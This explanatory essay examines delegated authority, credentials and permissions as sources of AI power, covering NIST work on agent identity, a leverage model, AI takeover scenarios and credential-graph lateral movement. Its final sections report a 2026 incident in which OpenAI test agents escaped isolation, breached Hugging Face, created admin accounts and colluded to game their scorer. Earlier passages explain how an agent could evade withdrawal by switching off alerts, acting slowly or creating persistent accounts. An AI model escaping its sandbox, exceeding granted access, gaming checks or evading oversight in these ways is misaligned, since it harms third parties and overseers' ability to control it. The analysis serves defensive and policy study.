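# Credentials, delegated authority and institutional permissions as sources of AI power

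## What delegated authority is and how it is exercised

Delegated authority is a right to act that one party, the principal, gives to another, usually with limits. The principal can be a person or an organisation. A bookkeeper who pays bills with the firm's money exercises delegated authority, as does an official who signs permits in a ministry's name. Organisations now also delegate authority to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools, accounts and services as well as by producing text. Such an agent can move money, change software or open a locked system without owning any of them.

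### An invoice, step by step

Suppose a furniture maker wants an AI agent to handle its supplier invoices. The finance director authorizes the agent to pay suppliers already on the company's list, up to €5,000 per payment, when an order and a delivery note match the invoice. The company is the principal, and it has the right to make these payments because the money is its own. The director can pass that right to the agent because her job gives it to her.

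A technician then opens an account for the agent in the company's accounting system and attaches permissions to it. Each permission allows one operation on a resource. The agent can read invoices, read purchase orders and mark an invoice as paid. The technician leaves out the permission to change a supplier's bank details, so the system will refuse if the agent tries to change them.

The bank needs a separate arrangement. The director logs in to the bank's website and allows the agent to create payments of up to €5,000 from the company's account. The bank's server then issues a token, a string of characters that the agent's software will send with every request. A token is one kind of credential, which is anything a system accepts as proof of identity or of a right to act. Passwords, keys and certificates are also credentials. Little of this technology is new. Version 2.0 of OAuth, a standard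 for creating, protecting and delivering such tokens, dates from 2012. The Model Context Protocol, through which AI agents find and use outside tools, also relies on OAuth, as Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The agent receives an emailed invoice for €3,200 of hinges, finds the order and the delivery note, and sends the bank a payment request with the token attached. The bank's server authenticates the request, which means establishing who is acting, by checking that the token is genuine, has not expired, and was issued by the bank for the furniture maker's agent. It also checks authorisation, or what the agent may do, by confirming that the token covers payments of this size from this account. Both checks pass, so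 the bank transfers €3,200, which the agent never owned, from the furniture maker to the supplier.

Suppose instead that the invoice is forged and the agent believes it is real, or that a thief has copied the token from a log file and sends the request from another machine. The bank's server runs the same checks and can get the same answers, because it examines the credential and not the intention behind the request. With the most common type of token, the "bearer" token, the bank can only infer who is acting. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, stresses that any person or program that gets hold of such a token can present it. Engineers can tie a token to a secret key that the sender must also hold, and banks screen for odd-looking payments, but neither measure reveals why someone wants the payment made.

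The director meant the agent to pay listed suppliers for goods that had arrived, but the token presented to the bank covers payments up to €5,000. The agent could therefore pay for hinges nobody delivered and stay within the token's limits while violating her instructions. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the standards group Decentralized Identity Foundation, treat this gap as a persistent problem because a credential can express a class of permitted actions while omitting the purposes and conditions of the original grant.

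*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of technical controls, adds two distinctions that matter in the invoice case. The first is between permission at one boundary and permission at the next. The agent may read invoices, but that does not entitle it to send them to an outside translation service, which would disclose the company's prices to a third party. The second is between information and authority. If the hinge supplier's invoice includes a line about a new bank account, the line may be a fact worth checking, but it cannot give the agent permission to pay there, since the supplier has no say over the furniture maker's money. A human bookkeeper usually understands this without help. An AI agent receives its principal's instructions and text from strangers in the same stream of words, so designers have to build in a way to separate them.

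### Whose authority the agent exercises

The agent never acquired a right of its own in this case. As Bucci and Lu write, "No automated system generates authority of its own". An agent can exercise only the authority that its principal holds or has been delegated. The furniture maker's agent gets its authority from the finance director, who gets hers from the company's board, which gets its authority from the law and the company's own rules. If the invoice agent hands part of its work to a second agent, that agent joins the chain and should receive no more authority than the first one had, and preferably less. Bucci and Lu argue that investigators must be able to reconstruct the whole chain of delegation afterward, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an action had any proper basis.

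The principle that all of an AI system's authority is borrowed concerns what the system may legitimately do and does not limit what it can do. Bucci and Lu distinguish authority, the right to act, from capability, the technical means to act. They observe that people keep the two apart partly through professional norms: an accountant who could empty an account knows that she is not allowed to. In software, the separation exists only where someone has built a check. Where the check is missing, an agent can act up to the limit of its capability, including making payments it has no authority to make.

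### How NIST frames the identity of AI agents

Official bodies have begun to treat delegated authority as an identity problem. The February 2026 concept paper came from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which works with companies to build and document example security systems. In it, Booth and colleagues describe agents as systems that can decide and act with limited human supervision to pursue complex goals. They want organisations to be able to tell an agent from a human user, control what each may do, and link an agent's actions to the person who authorised them.

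Much of the paper consists of questions. It asks how an agent can prove its authority to perform a specific action and how it might convey the intent of that action. It also asks how anyone can apply least privilege, the rule that an account should hold only the permissions its task needs, when nobody can fully predict what the agent will have to do. The question about intent is the bank's problem with the forged invoice, and the paper leaves it open. The paper also limits the planned project to agents inside an enterprise, where one organisation has a good view of both the agent and the systems it uses. It leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later work, which postpones a hard part of the invoice case, because the furniture maker's agent comes from outside the bank.

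The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a conference session that November. NIST had separately asked for views on the security of AI agents, and Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) reviewed the replies in May in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists the identity company Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson among those who wanted agents to have their own verifiable credentials, narrow authorisation, and revocation at machine speed. The filers broadly agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines were the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

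Since then NIST has moved faster on tokens than on agents. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that they cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should secure the issuing, checking and revoking of tokens. On agents, NIST has published the August blog post and a second in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). By mid-November the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offered a summary of the comments and invited more on a rolling basis. The page now refers to "SI agents", for "Super Intelligence", but the definition of an agent has barely changed. NIST had not yet published the draft project description, and the practice guide that the project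 is meant to produce will come later still. A company that deploys an agent today can therefore follow NIST's general rules for accounts and tokens, but has no finished NIST guide to agents.

### Five forms of authority

The right to make payments is the form of authority in the invoice case. Four others matter as much.

Administrator access includes permission to change a system's settings and other accounts' permissions. An agent that manages a company's email might use it to reset a forgotten password or close the account of someone who has left. Signing rights let the holder use a signing key, a secret number that produces digital signatures others accept as proof of origin or approval. If an agent releases a software publisher's updates and can apply the publisher's signature, customers' computers will accept those updates as the publisher's own. Organisations already plan to use agents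 in similar ways. Booth and colleagues list security work and software deployment among the likely uses of agents in companies, and both can require this kind of authority.

A formal office is a post to which the law or an organisation's rules attach powers, whoever fills it. A procurement officer can award a contract because the rules give the post that power, and the winning bidder need not know or care who made the choice. The standing to instruct people may involve no post or credential. If warehouse staff take each task from a scheduling agent's messages, they move pallets because they are in the habit of following the agent's instructions.

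Some forms of delegated authority depend on computer systems to carry out an instruction, and others depend on people. A server that receives a valid token or signature accepts it at once and will do the same for the next thousand. Warehouse staff who find an order odd can ask a supervisor or refuse. Authority over people is therefore less dependable, though it may also reach places where no computer system controls the outcome.

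The scheduling agent is also a difficult case for Bucci and Lu's scheme. They hold that a system exercises authority when it commits resources or changes the state of something, but not when it only analyses or recommends. By that test the scheduling agent has no authority, since people move every pallet. The test is useful for deciding where to put technical controls, but it doesn't adequately explain who determines what happens in the warehouse. Bucci and Lu themselves warn that people may be slow to question a machine's recommendations, especially when these come quickly and in bulk. The agent here has what is called real authority, which is effective control over a decision, regardless of who has the formal right to make it.

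### Granted, stolen and merely believed

An agent can hold any form of authority because it was granted or because it was stolen. The furniture maker's agent was granted the right to pay invoices when someone entitled to do so decided to give it the necessary permissions. Stolen authority works through the same credentials, but without that decision. The thief with the copied token has stolen authority, and so would an agent that came across a forgotten administrator password and used it. NIST raises that possibility in the August post and also warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. Granted and stolen authority can look the same to the server that checks the credential.

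An agent can exercise authority without a credential if others believe it has that authority. Suppose the invoice agent answers suppliers' emails from the company's address, and agrees when the hinge supplier asks for a price rise of four per cent. Nobody gave the agent the right to renegotiate prices, and no system holds a permission for it to do so, but the supplier has good reason to think the company has agreed. The supplier can sometimes enforce the agreement under the doctrine of apparent authority, which can bind a principal whose own conduct led others reasonably to believe that the agent was authorised.

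NIST says people commonly give an agent their own password, or run it on their own computer under their own user account. An employee who does this gives the agent access, perhaps without the right to do so, and other systems treat the agent's actions as the employee's. If a payment goes wrong, the records name a person who may never have seen it. NIST therefore wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

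How an agent got its authority also determines what the principal must do to end it. The furniture maker can simply withdraw a permission it granted, but it has to discover the theft before it can cancel the stolen token and issue another. It also has to write to the supplier to change the supplier's belief.

The same questions come up, on a much larger scale, in debates about catastrophic risk from AI. Some scenarios in those debates depend on whether an advanced AI system could gain enough power to override human decisions. A newly built system owns no money, land or factories, but it may have access to a company's code, email and bank account, and to the attention of its staff, as soon as it is deployed. Many companies may also deploy the same system at once. Writers disagree about how much this access would help an AI whose aims differ from those of its principals.

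## Why control over other people's resources can exceed ownership

An agent with delegated authority can use resources its principal already has, without first acquiring them as an owner must. Suppose an AI agent schedules the work of a data centre that holds $50 million of equipment. The agent chooses which computations run and when, while the company that owns the data centre pays for the electricity, replaces failed disks and employs the guards. The agent would need $50 million to buy the same machines and a good deal more to keep them running.

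The agent's actions also look normal to anyone watching. If an unknown buyer ordered a data centre's worth of computing, the seller would probably ask who was behind it. When the scheduling agent starts a large job, staff see the scheduler doing its usual work. How much the agent can direct depends on what the principal owns and how finely someone divided the permissions, so a single grant can give an agent that owns nothing control over assets it could never have bought.

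### A rough measure of leverage

One way to compare authority with ownership is to ask how much value an agent could direct before somebody stopped it:

usable value = value movable per day × days until withdrawal × share of actions neither blocked nor reversed

A hypothetical building-materials wholesaler lets an AI agent make up to 200 payments a day of up to $10,000 each, so the agent can move $2 million a day. If the company takes three days to notice a problem and withdraw the permission, the agent can move $6 million. If the company and its bank then recover half, $3 million stays where the agent sent it. That is 600 times what the agent could spend if it had only a $5,000 budget of its own.

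The $3 million is a maximum because it assumes that the account holds enough money, that every payment is as large as the limit allows and that nobody reacts for three days. The table shows the effect of changing each factor alone and then all three together, assuming payments are spread evenly around the clock.

| Case | Movable per day | Days until withdrawal | Share that stands | Usable value |
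|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $2,000,000 | 3 | 50% | $3,000,000 |
| Withdrawal after one hour | $2,000,000 | 1/24 | 50% | about $42,000 |
| Limit of $50 per payment | $10,000 | 3 | 50% | $15,000 |
| 99% blocked or reversed | $2,000,000 | 3 | 1% | $60,000 |
| All three changes | $10,000 | 1/24 | 1% | about $4 |

None of the three changes alone reduces the amount the agent controls below the $5,000 it might have owned. Withdrawing its access would do so only within about seven minutes, the time the agent needs to make one payment. A payment limit would have to be under $17. Blocking and reversal would have to be almost perfect, because one surviving payment out of 600 is worth $10,000. Together, the three changes leave the agent with only a few dollars. A company can therefore rely on several decent checks without an excellent one, provided they fail independently. An agent that could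 both raise its own payment limit and switch off the alerts would defeat two checks at once.

The factors also affect each other. If the wholesaler normally makes twenty payments a day, two hundred payments at the maximum would stand out, and the agent's authority might be withdrawn in an hour. An agent that added five payments of $3,000 a day would move only $15,000 daily, but over a hundred unnoticed days it could move $1.5 million, or $750,000 if half is recovered. Using authority slowly can therefore yield more than using it quickly if the checks mainly detect unusual volume.

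A thousand wholesalers in the starting position, all running the same AI system, would together expose $3 billion only if their agents acted at about the same time, or in ways that each company mistook for a local fault. If the agents acted at different times, the first company to notice could warn the others and the system's developer, which might shorten each company's three-day window to a few hours.

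### What an owner keeps

The model overstates the power of authority relative to ownership because it ends on the day the authority is withdrawn. The owner of the $5,000 still has it on the fourth day and, if nobody spends it, a year later. The owner can save it, lend it or use it for any lawful purpose without giving reasons.

An agent with delegated authority has none of that security. The wholesaler can cancel the permission on mere suspicion, without going to court. The bank's records list every payment with the account and token behind it, which helps investigators trace the money and recover some of it. The agent also needs the bank to process its requests, technicians to keep its servers running, and suppliers to ship the goods, and any of them can stop.

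Limits on what an agent can use resources for may matter most. Suppose the wholesaler's agent can pay only forty approved suppliers. It can still move $2 million a day and could seriously harm the company, but the money goes to firms that sell timber and cement. An agent with its own aims gains nothing unless one of those firms colludes with it. The model measures the value an agent moves, which can be far larger than the value it gains.

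Ownership has weaknesses too. A bank can freeze an account, and a court can order the seizure of its contents. An AI system's "own" budget would also probably sit in an account held by a person or a company, so the system's authority over it would still be delegated. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) mentions the possibility that some AI systems may effectively own themselves, but the wholesaler's agent is far from that. In practice, permissions and ownership differ in who has to act to remove them and on what grounds. A manager can end a permission in an afternoon, while taking someone's property usually requires a legal process.

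### How temporary authority becomes lasting

Authority gives its holder lasting power when the holder uses it to obtain something it keeps after the authority is withdrawn. With money, this depends on who controls the receiving accounts. If an accomplice of the agent controls accounts that received a tenth of the $3 million, the accomplice still has $300,000 after the token is cancelled, which is sixty times the agent's own budget. If honest suppliers received all $3 million, the agent has kept nothing, though the company may have lost a great deal.

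Access to information is easier to turn into lasting control, because nobody can withdraw a copied customer list or program from a computer they don't control. An agent can also use its authority to gain more authority, for example by using its permission to create accounts to set up one that keeps working after the company closes the agent's own.

An AI system could also copy itself onto other people's computers. Philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) contrasts two cases. In one, a laboratory notices that an AI system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. In the other, the system has hacked into an unknown number of computers around the world and copied itself onto them. Shutting down the original does little in the second case, and finding every copy might be very difficult.

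Dependence works differently because the resources stay within the principal's reach. A wholesaler that has dismissed its payment clerks cannot withdraw the agent one day and pay its suppliers the next. The company keeps the right to withdraw, but that right becomes harder to use, so the number of days in the model grows. Carlsmith lists making people more reliant among the ways an AI system might seek power, but a company can create the same reliance by cutting costs, without the system intending it.

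### Authority given and authority taken

Writers on catastrophic AI risk disagree about whether an AI system would mainly receive its power from people or seize it. The answer affects which defences could work.

In the main scenario of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), delegated authority plays a small part in how an AI system gains power. The system improves its own intelligence far beyond the human level, prepares in secret and then acts openly. During the secret phase, it behaves well while it is weak, so its developers let it out of its test environment and trust it with more authority. Bostrom calls its later switch from good behavior a treacherous turn. The system takes the rest of its power by hacking, acquiring money, recruiting helpers and finally building its own machinery.

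Bostrom doubts that electronic payment systems, military drones and other networked assets would much affect whether an AI system could take over, since one willing human helper might be enough for it to start with. In his view, the permissions people grant would speed up a takeover that the system's intelligence makes likely anyway, so restricting them would achieve little. This conclusion assumes that the system has no equal. A weaker system would rely more on other people's resources, so the argument that delegated access increases an AI's power is stronger for such a system.

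Carlsmith puts the handover of influence near the centre of his argument, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps premise by premise. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion, and that plan with an understanding of their own situation. In his argument, people become able to build such systems, some of the systems seek power against their designers' intentions, and this continues until humanity has permanently lost control of its future.

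People give AI systems this control at deployment, which Carlsmith defines as the point where a system moves into a position of real-world influence, including influence through people who follow its instructions. He treats deployment as one moment for simplicity but notes that it may be many small decisions that each give a system slightly more influence. He expects people to make those decisions because tests will have shown how useful the systems are, and because competitors will use the systems even if they don't. A system that seeks influence also has a reason to behave well until it gets some.

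His analogy is a laboratory that has bred chimpanzees cleverer than humans. The animals can design vaccines and win elections for whoever employs them, but they would seize power given the chance. At first the scientists keep them confined and give them harmless puzzles. Then a pandemic begins, or a candidate falls behind in the polls, and somebody decides that using them is worth the risk. The analogy shows well why cautious people might take that risk, but it assumes much of what is in dispute, since the reader knows from the start that the chimpanzees are disloyal.

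After being granted some control, a system may take more than people intended it to have. Carlsmith's examples include hacking, acquiring money or computing power, impersonating people and resisting shutdown. He distinguishes this from misusing authority already granted. In one of his cases, an AI system runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. People may suffer badly, but Carlsmith regards the system as much less dangerous because it has not tried to gain more control over anything or to stop its operators from removing it. A system can also take control without being granted any, by breaking out of its test environment, which he calls unintentional deployment.

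Carlsmith thinks that correction, meaning that people notice the power-seeking and stop it, might well be enough to avert catastrophe. Weaker systems will probably misbehave first, in places where developers can catch them, and their failures will serve as warnings. But he gives reasons not to rely on correction. Developers may fix the visible behaviour without fixing its cause, so that a system they penalise for lying learns to tell only lies they can't detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which attempts would fail, so the warnings may become rarer even if the problem remains. And some companies or governments may understand the warnings and carry on anyway, as happened with climate change.

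*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how people could use AI to seize power. A leader who attempts a coup today needs soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. That obstacle would shrink if AI systems loyal to the leader did those jobs. The state could have properly granted the AI systems their authority, and the leader would seize power by turning that authority against the state.

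A commenter on the version of *AI-enabled coups* posted to the LessWrong forum argues that someone who relies on AI systems to seize power has to trust them, and cannot easily use other people to control them. If the systems have aims of their own, they could use the authority the leader gave them to keep that power for themselves. The leader may have already removed the people who could have helped to get it back.

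Kulveit and colleagues describe how AI systems could gain control without seizing it. In their scenario, firms hand decisions on investment and suppliers to AI systems because the systems decide faster and better, and firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't. Governments do the same under pressure from rival states. Ministers still sign the laws, but AI systems draft them, advise on whether to pass them and interpret them. Every step can be lawful, and each system may do exactly what its principal asked.

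Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will remove a check on power, the need for human participation. States have depended on citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers, and even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its police. They compare the future they fear to states that live on oil revenue and so can ignore their citizens. In the model's terms, principals never withdraw authority, because any who did would fall behind. They also warn that familiar remedies may move the problem elsewhere. If governments tax AI profits and support citizens who have lost their jobs, those citizens come to depend on a government that no longer needs their participation.

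Stronger credentials and faster revocation help against an AI system that takes authority. They help much less in the world Kulveit and colleagues describe, where every permission is genuine and nobody wants to revoke it. Kulveit and colleagues propose starting with measurement, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. People could then at least see how much authority they had given away.

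### Whether people can limit the power they hand over

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main sceptical reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but deny that power must grow with them. They argue that writers in Bostrom's tradition give up too early on keeping capable systems from acquiring dangerous power, and then rely on making all-powerful systems benevolent.

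Many of the controls Narayanan and Kapoor propose come from ordinary engineering, and they closely fit the three factors of the leverage model. Least privilege reduces what an agent can move in a day. Monitoring, and circuit breakers that halt operations at a set threshold, shorten the time until the agent's authority is withdrawn. Designs that let people undo an agent's actions reduce the share of those actions that stands. Narayanan and Kapoor also count existing institutional controls, such as financial controls and safety regulation, as layers of protection.

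Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI systems have to earn authority. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible, which breaks traffic laws on the way. Its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of something important. This is a good answer to the fear of an AI that takes instructions too literally, but a weaker one to Carlsmith's worry about a system that passes every test because it understands what the testers want. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to help detect lies.

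Their confidence is conditional, since they think control is much more tractable if AI systems do not become meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI, and especially if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. Persuasion matters for authority because a sufficiently persuasive agent could get permissions it lacks by asking for them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. It also argues that a gradual start does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies, because its effects may be gradual only at first.

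Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most sharply with Kulveit and colleagues over whether competition favors well-controlled AI. They expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth using. They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo prospered while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which had worse safety records or practices, dropped out. Yet they concede that if a person must approve every action, the approver tends to approve without checking carefully or the company loses out to a less safe competitor. Kulveit and colleagues predict something similar for oversight in general.

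Narayanan and Kapoor also describe an industry where competition did not reward safety. Social media companies arguably neglected it without losing out in the market, partly because nobody could easily trace a particular harm to a particular feed. A stolen payment, like a car crash, has a date, a victim and a cause that investigators can find. A slow change in who really makes a company's decisions looks harder to trace, like the harms from social media. The sceptics' optimism therefore seems more justified for the wholesaler's bank account than for the gradual handover that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

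*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the gradual scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and criticizes such accounts for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. If progress stalled for some years, companies and governments would have time to notice which decisions they had handed over and to rebuild the staff and skills they need to take them back, though they might not do so.

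Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because much of it is classified and its dynamics are different. Their case for institutional controls therefore does not cover the armed forces, whose willingness to refuse orders is central to the argument about coups.

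## Administrator access and how one credential opens many systems

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend least privilege, monitoring and circuit breakers as controls. These controls exist largely as settings in computer systems, and somebody has to be able to change those settings. Administrator access is the power to change them, usually including the holder's own permissions.

If a technician gave the furniture maker's invoice agent administrator access to the accounting system, the rule against changing suppliers' bank details would still be in the settings, but the agent could remove it. The agent could also create a second account that would keep working if its own were closed, and turn off the log that records both changes.

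Administrators can also read credentials that belong to others. Programs have to prove their identity to other programs, so computers store passwords, keys and tokens. A web shop keeps a password for its customer database, for example, and a backup server keeps one for each machine it copies. Anyone with full control of a computer can generally read the credentials stored on it and use them to get into other systems, even though nobody decided to grant that access.

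### Counting what one account can reach

A graph can show how far access spreads from one credential. Each account, computer and service is a point, and an arrow runs from A to B whenever control of A yields a credential for B. The reach of A is every other point that someone starting at A can get to by following any number of arrows.

Suppose the furniture maker also has an AI agent that runs its IT help desk. The graph has six points: the help-desk agent's account, a sales laptop, a technician's account, the mail server, the backup server and the accounting system. Six arrows connect them:

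- Help-desk agent → sales laptop. The agent has administrator access to the laptop so that it can install software.
- Sales laptop → technician's account. The technician logged in to repair the laptop, which still holds the credential from her session.
- Technician's account → mail server. She administers it.
- Technician's account → backup server. She administers this too.
- Backup server → accounting system. The backup server stores a password for it.
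- Mail server → accounting system. The accounting system sends password-reset links by email, and whoever controls the mail server can read them.

We can find the agent's reach by starting at its account and repeatedly adding every point one arrow away. The first step adds the laptop, the second adds the technician's account, the third adds the mail server and the backup server, and the fourth adds the accounting system. A fifth step adds nothing, so the count is complete. The company gave the agent access to one machine, but the agent can reach all five other points.

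Removing a single arrow can change this a great deal or hardly at all:

| Arrow removed | What the help-desk agent still reaches | Points reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | Laptop, technician's account, mail server, backup server, accounting system | 5 |
| Sales laptop → technician's account | Laptop | 1 |
| Technician's account → mail server | Laptop, technician's account, backup server, accounting system | 4 |
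| Backup server → accounting system | Laptop, technician's account, mail server, backup server, accounting system | 5 |

Clearing the technician's old session from the laptop cuts the agent's reach from five points to one. Of the 14 pairs in the graph in which one point can reach another, eight depend on the arrow this removes. The technician keeps all her permissions and only has to stop leaving her credential on other people's laptops. Deleting the password on the backup server would not protect the company's accounts, because the mail server leads to the same place.

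The count is an upper limit. An arrow shows that a credential can be stolen, but an intruder may not find it, and a firewall may stop them from using it.

### The identity snowball study

Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, named this kind of spread an "identity snowball attack" and made what they believed was the first measurement of it inside a large organisation. Earlier researchers had used similar graphs, mostly to protect a few valuable machines, but the Microsoft researchers wanted to know how many ordinary machines could be the starting point for a very large intrusion.

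An intruder can spread from one computer to others without exploiting a flaw in the login system. When an employee logs in, her computer receives a ticket that lets it request access to other machines in her name, so she doesn't have to type her password each time. An intruder who controls the computer also controls the ticket. If the employee is an administrator on other machines, the intruder can take those over, wait for more people to log in to them, and do the same with their tickets.

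Dunagan and his co-authors collected 8.5 days of data from a single organisation in March 2007. Their graph contained about 198,000 machines, 92,000 accounts and 63,000 security groups, which are lists of accounts that share permissions. Its 4.5 million arrows led from machines to the accounts that had logged in to them, from accounts to the groups they belonged to, and from both accounts and groups to the machines they administered.

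The researchers then picked 1,000 machines at random from those used during the period. From 981 of them, an intruder could have reached more than 1,000 other machines. This figure pessimistically assumes that people keep logging in to the same machines, so any ticket will eventually reappear. The researchers therefore tested another scenario on 100 machines, using assumptions that favoured the defenders. Every ticket vanished immediately after login, and no login ever recurred. In the median case, the intruder still reached over 700 machines within a day and over 1,000 within four days.

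Heat-ray, the program they built, looks for a small set of arrows whose removal would break the graph into separate pieces. It estimates the value of removing an arrow partly by counting how many of the shortest routes between points use it, much as eight of the 14 pairs above run through the technician's old session. An administrator accepts or rejects each proposal, and the program uses those answers to learn which changes would stop people from doing their jobs.

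After one round of changes, the number of dangerous starting points fell from 981 in 1,000 to 453. After ten rounds it was 41. Heat-ray had proposed 9,000 changes, of which 1,745 were practical. The exercise took less than three hours, not counting the time needed to make the changes. The biggest early gains came from machines on which groups of several thousand accounts had administrator access, and from automated scripts that logged in to many machines with one powerful account.

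Simpler rules did much worse. When the researchers removed administrator access from the 167 groups that combined many members with many machines, more than 500 of the 1,000 starting points remained dangerous. When they confined powerful accounts to one machine each, more than 770 remained dangerous. With both rules in place, more than 240 still were. A permission that looks harmless to the person who grants it can still matter a great deal, because its effect depends on arrows elsewhere in the graph.

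These are calculations from recorded permissions and logins, and nobody carried out the attack across the organisation. Dunagan and colleagues expected many other organisations to be similarly exposed, but they had detailed data from only one, because such data could help intruders plan an attack. They knew of no identity snowball attack on a large enterprise's internal network at the time.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

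In July 2026, AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they moved from one credential to the next. OpenAI had not intended this; it was testing how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and had reduced their usual refusals to measure their full ability (OpenAI, 2026). According to OpenAI's later technical report, an internal research model drove most of the intrusion and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

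Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), a security vendor's analysis of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describes how AI agents used credentials to gain access to Hugging Face's systems. On the evening of 11 July, the agents read one stored object that held 136 keys. Hugging Face traces everything that came afterwards to that read. One of the keys let the agents enrol their own machines in the company's private network. Another credential belonged to a broker, a service that connects users and programs to the company's clusters (groups of computers that run as one system). Hugging Face had given the broker a single credential for many clusters, with full administrator rights on each. The agents used it to gain full administration of two clusters within one second.

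In a graph of Hugging Face's systems, the stored object would have 136 arrows leading out of it, and the broker's credential would have one for every cluster that accepted it. Giving each cluster its own credential would have reduced the number of arrows leading out of any one credential. This would have helped much less if Hugging Face had kept all the new credentials in the same object, because one read would still have returned them all.

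The two companies describe the result differently. Delinea reports, from Hugging Face's account, that the agents reached most of the clusters where the shared credential had full rights. OpenAI describes administrator-level access to one cluster and a program with control over its host machine in another, and says that the broker listed about 54 destinations. The descriptions may differ partly because of whether they count what a credential allowed or what the agents did with it. OpenAI says the agents went from their first command on a single Hugging Face machine to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

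The agents used only a small part of what they could reach. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the test they were taking. The only customer records they read were operational data about search queries. They also downloaded four private code repositories and proposed a change to one, which never entered released software. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no sign of tampering with its public models, datasets and applications.

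The last agent action that Hugging Face could recover took place at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. By the time it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, the company had revoked and replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines, but it did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected the intrusion with its own tests only on 20 July, a week after that last action, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

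Agents had meanwhile also gained administrator access inside OpenAI and used it to create accounts. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to become administrators again. The next day, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to take part in the attack.

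Faults in the test had made many of these agents' tasks impossible, and the agents looked for another way to pass. OpenAI and Hugging Face first concluded that the agents were trying to steal the solutions. Wijk and his co-authors found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out what to submit, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Some recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway.

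Communication between agents also made each credential more useful. An agent that recovered a Hugging Face credential could post it for the others, and OpenAI found that agents in separate tests did use credentials shared this way. Hundreds of agents could therefore use the access gained by the most successful one.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. Because there was so much material, they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Their data cover only agents that used the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The figure of 700 out of 1,200 therefore describes agents that had already joined a group devoted largely to cheating,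 and it does not estimate the share of all agents that would attack another company.

Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have done this. According to Delinea, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' production systems during misconfigured security tests. Some of the techniques were as basic as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic had looked for such cases because of the Hugging Face breach.

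### New evidence about AI, or an old failure of permissions

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026), a security engineer, treats the incident as an ordinary operational failure. He points out that OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents could all reach one shared service, and that many logged in with the same credential, so the service could not tell them apart. A responder who investigated suspicious activity on 27 June advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the first compromise, OpenAI left in place the material that agents later used to repeat it. Horatau concludes that almost everything OpenAI presents as a capability of the model also depended on the environment.

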